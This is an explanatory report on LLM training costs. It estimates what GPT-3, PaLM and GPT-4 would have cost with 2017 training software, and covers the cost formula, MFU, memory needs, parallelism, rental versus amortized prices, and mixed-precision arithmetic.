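# What GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 would have cost to train with 2017 software

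## What a training run costs and what systems engineering changes

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. Developers do this on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), PaLM (Google, 2022) and GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) were among the largest models of their day. All three are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

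The transformer design existed in 2017, but much of the software for training one at this size did not. Over the following years, engineers learned to do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, to cut the traffic between a chip and its memory, and to split one model efficiently across many chips. This work, called systems engineering, makes a given training computation run faster, or fit on given hardware, without changing what the model learns. One way to value it is to estimate what GPT-3 would have cost to train with 2017 software, using the same parameters, text and chips as OpenAI did. This is a same-run comparison, since only the software changes.

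### The cost formula

The cost of the chips for a run follows from four numbers:

**cost = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × MFU) × price per chip-second**

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the run needs. Peak throughput is the most operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip can deliver, according to its maker. Real runs fall short of this peak, and model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the fraction of it they reach, counting only operations that the model needs. Dividing training compute by the product of peak throughput and MFU gives chip-seconds, which the last term converts into money. The number of chips doesn't affect the cost as long as MFU stays the same, because twice as many chips finish in half the time. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide from an open-source research group, gives the same relation as compute = throughput × time. The formula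 excludes salaries and failed experiments.

Training a dense transformer, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through every weight, takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues give this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running a token through the model takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from that token takes about 4 more per weight, because training needs one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the inputs to each layer, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls this estimate the usual convention.

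The rule leaves out the computation that compares tokens with one another. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, estimates this computation as a share of the rest at context length ÷ (8 × model width). For GPT-3, which has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is about 2%. Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction. They send each token through only some of their weights, so the parameter count in the formula should include only those weights.

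As a small example of the formula, suppose a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens of text. The chip has a peak of 300 trillion operations per second (300 TFLOP/s) and costs $0.0005 per second, or $1.80 per hour, and the software reaches 40% MFU.

- Training compute: 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Throughput per chip: 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s
- Chip time: 1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ = 1 million chip-seconds
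- Cost: 1,000,000 × $0.0005 = $500

With software that reaches only 10% MFU, the same run costs $2,000. An MFU of 40% is realistic. NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from 2020, has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, and EleutherAI advises that anyone getting well below 120 TFLOP/s on it, about 38% of that peak, probably has a fault in the model or hardware configuration.

How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* applies the same calculation to a full-scale run, that of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which needed 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak speed of 459 TFLOP/s. At 40% MFU the run takes about 44 days. At 20% it would take about 88 days and cost twice as much.

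### A training step and what it keeps in memory

A training run repeats one step many thousands of times, each time with a new batch of text. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. The program then compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and computes an error, the loss. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This requires the activations from the forward pass. In the weight update, an optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients (momentum) and one of their squares (variance).

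All of this has to sit in the chips' memory, and the weights are the smaller part of it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam in mixed precision, where most arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Momentum | 4 |
| Variance | 4 |

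At 16 bytes per parameter, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 needs 24 GB of memory before storing any activations, although its weights take up only 3 GB. On GPUs with 32 GB, ordinary software that put a full copy of the model on every chip ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need 2,800 GB, the entire memory of thirty-five 80 GB A100s. Storing fewer bytes per parameter does not close a gap of that size. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* estimates that a 96 GB chip can hold no more than about 9 billion parameters, even at 10 bytes each, without gradients or a 32-bit copy of the weights.

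Activations come on top, and they grow with the amount of text in the batch. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the bytes that each layer stores in 16-bit training:

**activation memory per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)**

Here s is the sequence length, b the number of sequences, h the width of the model and a the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens. For GPT-3 (s = 2,048, h = 12,288, a = 96, with 96 layers), a single sequence takes about 275 GB. Training software commonly reduces this to about 5 GB by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This requires an extra forward pass, which adds 2 operations per parameter and token to the original 6.

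### Why moving data can take longer than arithmetic

A chip stores most of its data away from the circuits that do arithmetic, so a program needs time both to compute and to move data. The computing time is the number of operations divided by the number the chip can do per second, and the moving time is the number of bytes divided by the number it can move per second. If the chip does both at once, the longer of the two determines how long the program takes. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, lists NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A program that does fewer than about 295 operations for every byte it moves therefore leaves some of the H100's arithmetic capacity unused.

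Multiplying large matrices easily meets this threshold because each weight, once loaded, is used for every token in the batch. Around 300 tokens per copy of the model are enough. Simpler operations don't reuse data this way. Doubling a 16-bit number takes one operation but moves four bytes, two read from memory and two written back. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, describes the standard remedy, kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one GPU program (a kernel) so that intermediate results don't have to go to memory and back. Two cosines in a row take almost exactly as long as one when they are fused.

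Hardware trends have made such remedies more valuable. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and bandwidth between chips 30-fold.

Those links matter because developers split the work across chips. In data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, so each finishes the backward pass with different gradients. The chips have to average these gradients before updating the weights, or the copies would drift apart into many poorly trained models. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of weights, not on how much text each chip has processed. In the textbook's calculation, a TPU v5p that exchanges gradients along one axis of its network must process at least 2,550 tokens per step for the arithmetic to take longer than the exchange. Above that threshold,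 software can hide the exchange by sending one layer's gradients while the chip computes the next layer's.

On good hardware, the slowdown from exchanging data between GPUs can be small even when the exchange doesn't overlap with computation. Korthikanti and colleagues went from 280 to 2,240 A100s without such overlap by running eight copies of a 530-billion-parameter model side by side. Each step lengthened from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds, and MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. They used a supercomputer with fast links, and the slowdown would be greater on slower networks.

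### MFU and hardware utilization

For a single chip training a dense transformer, MFU works out as follows:

**MFU = tokens per second × 6 × parameters ÷ peak FLOP/s**

MFU has to be calculated from the peak for the number format in use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) uses datasheet peaks for the A100 of 312 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 156 TFLOP/s in its accelerated mode for 32-bit numbers. A run at 60% MFU in the slower mode gets 94 TFLOP/s, while a 16-bit run at 40% gets 125. The 16-bit run is cheaper despite its lower MFU, so MFU alone ranks software fairly only within one number format.

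Hardware utilization has the same denominator as MFU but counts every operation the chip executes, including those it repeats to save memory, so it can hide a large saving. Korthikanti and colleagues timed a model of GPT-3's size on 64 A100s. A step took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation of activations. It took 13.75 seconds with a newer method, which recomputes only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little computation, and spreads others across the chips. The newer method reached 51.4% MFU and 52.8% hardware utilization. The step times imply an MFU of 39% for the slower method, which executes about 8 operations for every 6 the model needs, so its hardware utilization was about 52%. Hardware utilization was therefore almost the same for both methods, although the newer one cost a quarter less.

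In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023) chose MFU over measured hardware throughput because measured throughput depends on the system and the implementation. Their best configuration, for a 13-billion-parameter model on A100s, reached 70.5% MFU.

Monitoring tools from chip makers also report "GPU utilization", which is even less informative. It is typically the share of time the GPU is running any program at all. In Enskat and Wiesner's single-GPU tests, it levelled off near 90% on NVIDIA cards, while average MFU at the largest batch size ranged from 28% to 44% across the devices. On an AMD card, it was 100% at every batch size, including the smallest, where MFU was around 1%.

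### Which term each kind of systems work changes

When we compare the same run under different software, the training compute and the price of a chip-second are fixed. Software can therefore change only the two terms in the denominator, or whether the run is possible at all.

| Systems work | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | The usable peak throughput |
| Kernel fusion | MFU, through less memory traffic |
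| Hiding communication behind arithmetic | MFU, through less idle time |
| Avoiding recomputation | MFU, while hardware utilization may stay flat |
| Model parallelism and sharding | Whether the model fits in memory, and then MFU |

The last row covers methods that split a model, or the data that goes with it, across chips. Without them, GPT-3 could not be trained, so there would be no MFU to put into the formula. Buying more chips would not help, because plain data parallelism requires every chip to have room for a complete copy of the model.

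The gains in different rows also overlap. A 16-bit number takes half as many bytes as a 32-bit one, so low precision speeds up memory traffic as well as arithmetic. Splitting a model frees memory, which can make recomputation unnecessary. Measuring each gain separately and multiplying them together therefore risks counting some savings twice.

FLOP counts don't measure any of this, because they are the same before and after. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared training frameworks on the same hardware and workload, each in its best-tuned configuration, and found one running up to 3 times slower than another. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) showed where such gaps can come from in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, which profiled a layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only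 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of operations, mostly simple steps limited by memory traffic, took the remaining 39%. Removing that 39% would make the layer 1.6 times as fast and leave its FLOP count almost unchanged. By fusing operations and improving data layouts, Ivanov and colleagues ran 1.3 times as fast as general-purpose frameworks.

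## The real runs and the 2017 software they are compared with

An estimate of what 2017 software would have added to the cost of training has to start from the actual cost. The important figures for GPT-3 come from OpenAI, and most of those for PaLM come from Google. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's size or training compute, so every figure for that model is a leak or an outside estimate.

| | GPT-3 | PaLM | GPT-4 |
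|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ (disclosed) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (calculated from size and data) | 2.15 × 10²⁵ (leaked) |
| Chips | V100s, perhaps 10,000 | 6,144 TPU v4 (disclosed) | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s (leaked) |
| Duration | 14.8 days, if on 10,000 chips (calculated) | about 64 days | 90 to 100 days (leaked) |
| MFU | 20% (from a disclosed speed) | 46% (disclosed) | 32% to 44% (calculated) |
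| Chip-hours (calculated) | 3.55 million | 5.5 to 9.4 million | 43 to 60 million |

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the training run, and OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³.

The speed of the run became public through a study of energy use. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, asked OpenAI how fast its V100 GPUs had trained GPT-3, and the answer was 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip. The V100's peak is 125 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the run reached about 20% of it. Compute and speed together give the chip time:

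- Chip-seconds: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.46 × 10¹³) = 1.28 × 10¹⁰
- GPU-hours: 1.28 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 3,600 = 3.55 million, or about 405 years on a single GPU

*Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (Brakel, Odyurt and Varbanescu, 2024) lists a slightly higher utilization of 21.3%, which Google derived for its paper on PaLM. Using it would change the cost by about 8%. The lower number is better to use because it follows directly from the speed OpenAI gave.

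The often-repeated claim that GPT-3 trained for 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs is less well supported than it looks. Patterson and colleagues took the GPU count from an NVIDIA press release and calculated the duration from it. The cost estimate uses neither number.

The best-known price for GPT-3, $4.6 million, is also an outside estimate. It comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article Li wrote for the cloud provider Lambda. Li assumed 28 TFLOP/s per V100, which gives 355 GPU-years, and multiplied by $1.50 per GPU-hour, the lowest cloud price Lambda could find. The assumed speed is twice the V100's 32-bit peak. It leaves out the chip's Tensor Cores, special circuits for multiplying 16-bit matrices, because Li expected real programs to gain much less from them than their peak speed suggests. Although 28 TFLOP/s is less than a quarter of the V100's true peak, it is close to the speed OpenAI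 measured, which was a fifth of that peak. At OpenAI's measured speed, the same hourly price gives $5.3 million.

OpenAI used complex software to get even this 20%. According to Li, OpenAI split the model both within each matrix multiplication and across layers, on a Microsoft-provided cluster with fast links.

### PaLM

Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. This took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* describes training on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two groups called pods, with data parallelism between the pods and a mixture of data and model parallelism inside each. Brakel and colleagues list 12-way model parallelism and no pipeline parallelism.

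Google introduced MFU in its PaLM paper. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reports an MFU of 46% for PaLM. The TPU v4 has a peak of 275 TFLOP/s, so each chip did about 127 TFLOP/s of useful work, five times as much as a V100 did for GPT-3. At that speed the run needs 5.5 million chip-hours, or 37 days on all 6,144 chips.

PaLM's training run took about 64 days. It used at most 9.4 million chip-hours, the total if every chip was in use throughout. MFU measures speed while training is going well, so it excludes time lost to restarts, repeated steps and periods when part of the machine is idle. PaLM's real cost could therefore have been up to 1.7 times what the cost formula gives with the published MFU.

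PaLM's efficiency is also partly due to its design. In a standard transformer, each layer first compares tokens with one another (attention) and then processes each token separately (the feedforward part). PaLM does both at once, which suits the hardware better. Google therefore warns that PaLM's 46% is not directly comparable with the figures for GPT-3 and other standard models. The design also complicates a comparison with older software, because keeping the model fixed means running the 2017 software with a layer that Google designed for speed years later.

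Google Research reports a hardware utilization of 57.8% for PaLM. Dividing this by the MFU shows that the chips executed about 1.25 operations for each one the model needed. PaLM's training therefore still recomputed some activations to save memory. Recomputing all of them would have raised the ratio to about 1.33.

### GPT-4

Most figures for GPT-4 go back to Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report that the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis says is based on many sources. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* brought its main points to a wider audience, describing GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of about $63 million.

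The leaked numbers fit together reasonably well. A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also published by SemiAnalysis, put the training compute at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 and by 13 trillion tokens gives 276 billion parameters used per token. This is about 15% of the 1.8 trillion parameters the firm gives for the whole model, which is plausible for a design that sends each token through two of its experts. But all these numbers come from one firm, so their agreement shows only that the account is consistent.

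On the number of chips, the account has changed. The 2023 version had about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at an MFU of 32% to 36%. Patel and Nishball keep the compute and the duration but give about 20,000 A100s. With fewer chips doing the same work in the same time, each must have been faster:

- 25,000 A100s: 54 to 60 million GPU-hours, MFU of 32% to 35%
- 20,000 A100s: 43 to 48 million GPU-hours, MFU of 40% to 44%

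No public source settles which is right. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, still uses a duration of 90 to 100 days, so the duration has held up better than the chip count. The uncertainty affects the comparison with 2017 software because GPT-4's MFU is one of the two numbers being compared. If GPT-4 ran at 44% instead of 32%, the ratio of its MFU to any given 2017 MFU is 1.4 times as large.

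### Rental price and the cost of ownership

Published costs for the same training run differ mostly in how they price the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that using it for the final run cost $40 million, including electricity.

The second number is an amortized cost, mostly the value the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips offer more for the same money. GPT-4's training finished in August 2022, when the A100 was about two years old. Hardware bought for $800 million would have been worth roughly $450 million by the start of the run. Over 95 days it would lose a little more than 8% of that, or about $38 million. Electricity makes up the rest of the amortized cost.

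The alternative is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud rental price, which also covers the provider's other costs and profit. This gives results about twice as high on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) estimates $78 million for GPT-4, based on rental prices. That figure is consistent with the leaked chip-hours at common rental prices. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that running 100,000 A100s for about three months would cost $300 million, or roughly $1.40 per GPU-hour. At that price, GPT-4's 43 to 60 million GPU-hours would cost between $60 million and $84 million.

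According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a still higher figure of "more than" $100 million, without a breakdown. This could be consistent with the other estimates if it covers more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. On that basis, they put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, excluding salaries.

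The same method also works for GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues list a V100 at $11,458, then add 69% for the rest of the server and 23% on top of that for the network, for a total of about $23,800 per chip. After about 1.7 years of depreciation, that hardware is worth about $13,700 per chip when training starts. Using 405 GPU-years of it costs about $1.8 million. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, which adds about $100,000 at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. As a check, Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, and dividing that by their median of 2.2 also gives $1.8 million.

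| | At rental prices | Amortized hardware and energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million to $5.3 million | about $1.9 million (calculated) |
| PaLM | more than $12 million | about $2 million to $3 million (calculated) |
| GPT-4 | $63 million to $78 million | $40 million |

PaLM's rental figure is the AI Index estimate, reported in Silicon Republic's *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns*. The gap between the columns is widest for PaLM because Google makes its own chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 costs Google about $5,200, while a GPU of equal performance would sell for about $12,100.

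These amounts are all imprecise. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortized costs accurate to within a factor of three or four for GPUs and five for TPUs. They could test the method on OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, because Meta's training log recorded both the hours and an hourly price. The logged cost was $1.98 million, while their rental estimate was $1.5 million and their amortized estimate was $0.7 million. Rental prices therefore give a closer estimate for a developer that pays by the hour.

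The price assumed for the chips affects the total cost of a run much more than it affects the ratio between the cost with 2017 software and the actual cost. If 2017 software had needed five times as many chip-hours, the rental cost would be five times as high whether a chip-hour cost $1 or $3. In very long runs, the amortized cost grows more slowly than the number of chip-hours, because chips lose less value each year as they age. If GPT-4's run had taken ten times as long on the same machines, about two and a half years, the hardware would have lost only about seven times as much value. Rental prices avoid this complication, so they are the simpler basis for a comparison.

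### What developers had in 2017

The people who wrote the 2017 software were training much smaller models. The larger of the two transformers Google presented that year had 0.21 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is more than 800 times that size. A model that small fits easily on one GPU, so developers had little reason to build tools for splitting models across several.

| Technique | State in 2017 |
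|---|---|
| Training in 32-bit numbers | Standard |
| Data parallelism | Standard |
| Activation recomputation | Published in 2016 |
| Placing layers on different GPUs | Possible, but only one GPU works at a time |
| Mixed precision | Hardware support from June, full method published in October |
| Pipeline parallelism with small batches in flight | Published in 2018 |
| Tensor parallelism for large transformers | Published in 2018 and 2019 |
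| Sharding of optimizer data | Published in 2019 |
| Fused attention kernels | In wide use from 2022 |

Activation recomputation was already available in 2017, so the baseline doesn't have to store all of GPT-3's activations. The remaining memory problem is mainly storing the weights, gradients and optimizer data.

Placing layers on different GPUs solves this problem but leaves each GPU idle much of the time, because it has to wait for the previous GPU's output and then for the backward pass to return. Brakel and colleagues describe how a pipeline reduces this idle time. It splits the batch into small pieces and passes each one on as soon as it is ready, so that several GPUs can work on different pieces at once.

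Mixed precision became usable during 2017, so whether it counts as 2017 software depends on the month chosen. Epoch AI's rules for estimating the compute of older models treat 16-bit training as usable from 22 June 2017, the date they give for the release of the V100 and for a software update that made 16-bit training possible on its predecessor, the P100. The method that made such training reliable for many kinds of models followed in October. A developer who started a large run in the middle of 2017 would almost certainly have used 32-bit numbers, but one who started in December might not have. This report calculates the effect of mixed precision separately, so readers who prefer the later date can leave that factor out.

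Mixture-of-experts layers, the design attributed to GPT-4, were also feasible in 2017. Google researchers published a version for large networks at the start of that year, though not for transformers.

### A training run from 2017

2017 software could train some models quickly. Google trained its original large Transformer in 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs in one machine. Patterson and colleagues measured 6.7 TFLOP/s per chip for this model and hardware, so the run used 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, about one twenty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

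The Transformer's 6.7 TFLOP/s was between 63% and 72% of the P100's peak for 32-bit arithmetic, which is 9.3 to 10.6 TFLOP/s depending on the version of the chip. That utilization is more than three times GPT-3's 20%. Patterson and colleagues list a peak of 19 TFLOP/s for the P100, which would make the utilization 35%, but the hardware data in Cottier and colleagues show that 19 TFLOP/s is the peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The chip does 32-bit arithmetic at half that speed.

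But Patterson and colleagues published their measurement in 2021 and may have used somewhat newer software than Google had in 2017, although the training time is the one Google originally reported. It was also easier to get close to peak speed on the P100. The chip can move about 0.73 trillion bytes per second, so a program needs only about 13 operations per byte to use all of its 32-bit arithmetic. On a V100 with Tensor Cores, a program needs about 140, because peak arithmetic speed rose 13-fold between the two chips and memory bandwidth rose by only about a quarter. Software that reached 70% on the P100 would therefore not have reached 70% of the V100's 16-bit peak.

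In this run, which used eight GPUs, 32-bit numbers and a small model, 2017 software left at most about a third of the arithmetic capacity unused, so even perfect software could have made it at most about 1.6 times as fast. Larger savings from later software have to come from faster number formats, chips that do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply data, models that don't fit on one GPU, and clusters of thousands of GPUs, none of which this run involved.

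Each of GPT-3's V100s did 3.7 times as much useful work per second as one of the Transformer's P100s, despite lower utilization, because the V100's peak 16-bit speed is much higher.

### What the comparison keeps fixed

The question "What would GPT-3 have cost with 2017 software?" can be read in several ways, and the answers differ by far more than the uncertainty in the chip-hours.

SemiAnalysis has made a real same-run comparison, though with much more recent software. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) uses results for a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, MFU with 16-bit numbers rose from 34% to 54%. With 8-bit numbers, the projected cost of training on all 300 billion tokens fell from $218,000 to $162,000. Only the software changed, so the whole saving came from systems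 engineering.

A same-result comparison lets the developer choose another model that predicts text equally well, which is closer to what a real team would do. A team that could not split GPT-3 efficiently might instead train a model with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That takes about the same compute and less than a third of the memory for weights and optimizer data, and research since 2020 suggests that the model would do at least as well. Lacking model parallelism would then add less to the cost. But the team would be using knowledge about model size and data that nobody had in 2017, so the comparison would no longer measure the effect of the software alone.

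Patterson and colleagues give an example of a model that needs fewer operations but performs them more slowly. The Evolved Transformer, a variant that Google found by automated search, matches the accuracy of the large Transformer with 36% fewer operations. On P100s it saved only 9% of the training time, because it ran at 4.7 TFLOP/s while the large Transformer ran at 6.7. On Google's TPU v2 it saved 23%. A same-result comparison measures only the net saving in time, while a same-run comparison would miss the saving in operations because it holds the model fixed.

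The choice of chips matters just as much for PaLM and GPT-4. NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020 and Google the TPU v4 in 2021, so no 2017 program could have run on them unchanged. Keeping these chips means imagining 2017 techniques adapted to later hardware. Using 2017 chips avoids this, but the estimate then includes several years of hardware progress as well as software progress. At the speed OpenAI got from its V100s in 2020, GPT-4 would need about 243 million GPU-hours, four to six times what it reportedly took on A100s, and none of that increase comes from using 2017 software. The problem hardly arises for GPT-3, because the V100 is a 2017 chip, so GPT-3 is the cleanest of the three cases as well as the best documented.

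Mixing these choices can produce impressive but meaningless ratios. For example, GPT-3's training cost fell by a factor of 33, from $5.3 million at 2020 rental prices to the $162,000 that Patel and Nishball calculate for December 2024. Newer chips, 8-bit numbers, better software and a price that excludes the rental margin all contribute to that factor.

The remaining question is how much to assume the 2017 engineers could have worked out themselves. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs at least 88 V100s with 32 GB each just for weights, gradients and optimizer data. If the layers are spread over 88 GPUs and only one works at a time, each is idle for about 99% of the run, and the cost is almost 88 times what it would be with all of them busy. Splitting the batch into pieces lets many GPUs work at once, and the idea is simple enough that competent engineers facing a bill that size would probably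 have found it within weeks. Allowing only published 2017 methods therefore gives an upper bound on the cost, and most of that bound is due to the absence of this one technique.

An A100 performs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at up to 19.5 TFLOP/s. Its accelerated 32-bit mode peaks at 156 TFLOP/s, and developers can switch it on with almost no work. Excluding that mode from the comparison makes the estimated slowdown from losing 16-bit arithmetic up to eight times as large.

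Comparing the same run on the original chips, with such easy substitutes allowed, comes closest to measuring the value of systems engineering, because it counts only what was hard to do without later engineers' work. The strict version, which allows no such substitutes, gives an upper bound.

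## Training without low-precision arithmetic

Mixed precision means doing most arithmetic in 16-bit numbers while keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. With only 32-bit arithmetic, training GPT-3 on the same V100s would have cost roughly 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. The V100's peak speed is 8 times higher in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, but OpenAI reached only a fifth of the 16-bit peak, so the cost would have risen by less than a factor of 8. For GPT-4 and PaLM, the increase depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic, because their chips can run 32-bit programs partly in lower precision.

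### How mixed precision works

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine how many digits it has.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
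| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

FP16 has a narrow range, which makes it hard to train with. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, showed how to do it without losing accuracy. One training step works like this:

1. The program rounds the 32-bit weights, called the master copy, to FP16.
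2. The forward pass multiplies FP16 matrices and adds up the products in 32 bits.
3. The program multiplies the loss by a constant, such as 1,024.
4. The backward pass computes FP16 gradients, which are all 1,024 times too large.
5. The program converts the gradients to 32 bits and divides them by 1,024.
6. The optimizer updates the master copy.

The 32-bit addition in step 2 matters because each entry of a matrix product is the sum of thousands of products, and FP16 has too few digits to add them accurately. Above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers, so a program that counts up by 1 in FP16 never gets past 2,048. The V100's Tensor Cores avoid this problem in hardware. According to NVIDIA (2017), they multiply FP16 numbers without rounding the products and can add the results in FP32.

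The master copy prevents a similar loss in the weights. Suppose a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.0002. The next FP16 number above 1 is about 1.001, so 1.0002 rounds back to 1 and the weight never changes. In 32 bits, ten updates bring it to 1.002. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech model without a master copy, its accuracy was 80% worse in relative terms.

Steps 3 and 5 are called loss scaling. FP16 turns any number much smaller than 6 × 10⁻⁸ into zero, and many gradients are that small. A gradient of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero, but 1,024 times that number is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every gradient by the same constant, because each gradient is a derivative of the loss. Dividing the gradients by that constant in 32 bits then restores their original size.

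Some models can't train in low precision without loss scaling. In Narang and colleagues' experiments, an object detector failed to train until they multiplied the loss by 8. A language model went wrong after 300,000 steps without scaling, but matched the 32-bit run with a scaling factor of 128. Six image classifiers needed no scaling.

No fixed scaling factor is right for every model. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the gradients in a network's first layer became zero without scaling, and more than a third still did with a factor of 65,536. But too large a factor pushes other gradients above FP16's maximum of 65,504. Software therefore adjusts the factor during training. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) used a version that lowers the factor whenever a number overflows and raises it after 2,000 updates without an overflow.

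BF16 makes loss scaling unnecessary because it has as many exponent bits as FP32, so small gradients don't round to zero. It stores fewer significant digits than FP16. Google engineers first used BF16 to reduce the data they sent between machines. In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues simulated BF16 arithmetic on 32-bit hardware for image, speech, translation and recommendation models. Their results matched 32-bit training in the same number of steps, with no changes to the training settings. They still added products in 32 bits and kept a 32-bit copy of the weights.

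### The penalty for GPT-3

Ott and colleagues ran the most useful speed test for estimating the penalty of training GPT-3 without low-precision arithmetic. They trained a 210-million-parameter translation Transformer on eight V100s, first in 32-bit arithmetic and then in mixed precision, with the same batch size.

| | 32-bit | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 54,000 | 143,000 |
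| Training time | 1,429 minutes | 495 minutes |
| Speed per GPU (calculated) | 8.5 TFLOP/s | 22.5 TFLOP/s |
| Share of the format's peak (calculated) | 54% | 18% |

With mixed precision, the model processed 2.6 times as many tokens per second and reached the target loss 2.9 times as fast, with no drop in translation quality. The calculated speeds assume 6 operations per parameter per token, which is only approximate for a translation model. Still, the calculated 22.5 TFLOP/s is close to the 24.6 TFLOP/s that OpenAI measured for GPT-3 on the same type of chip.

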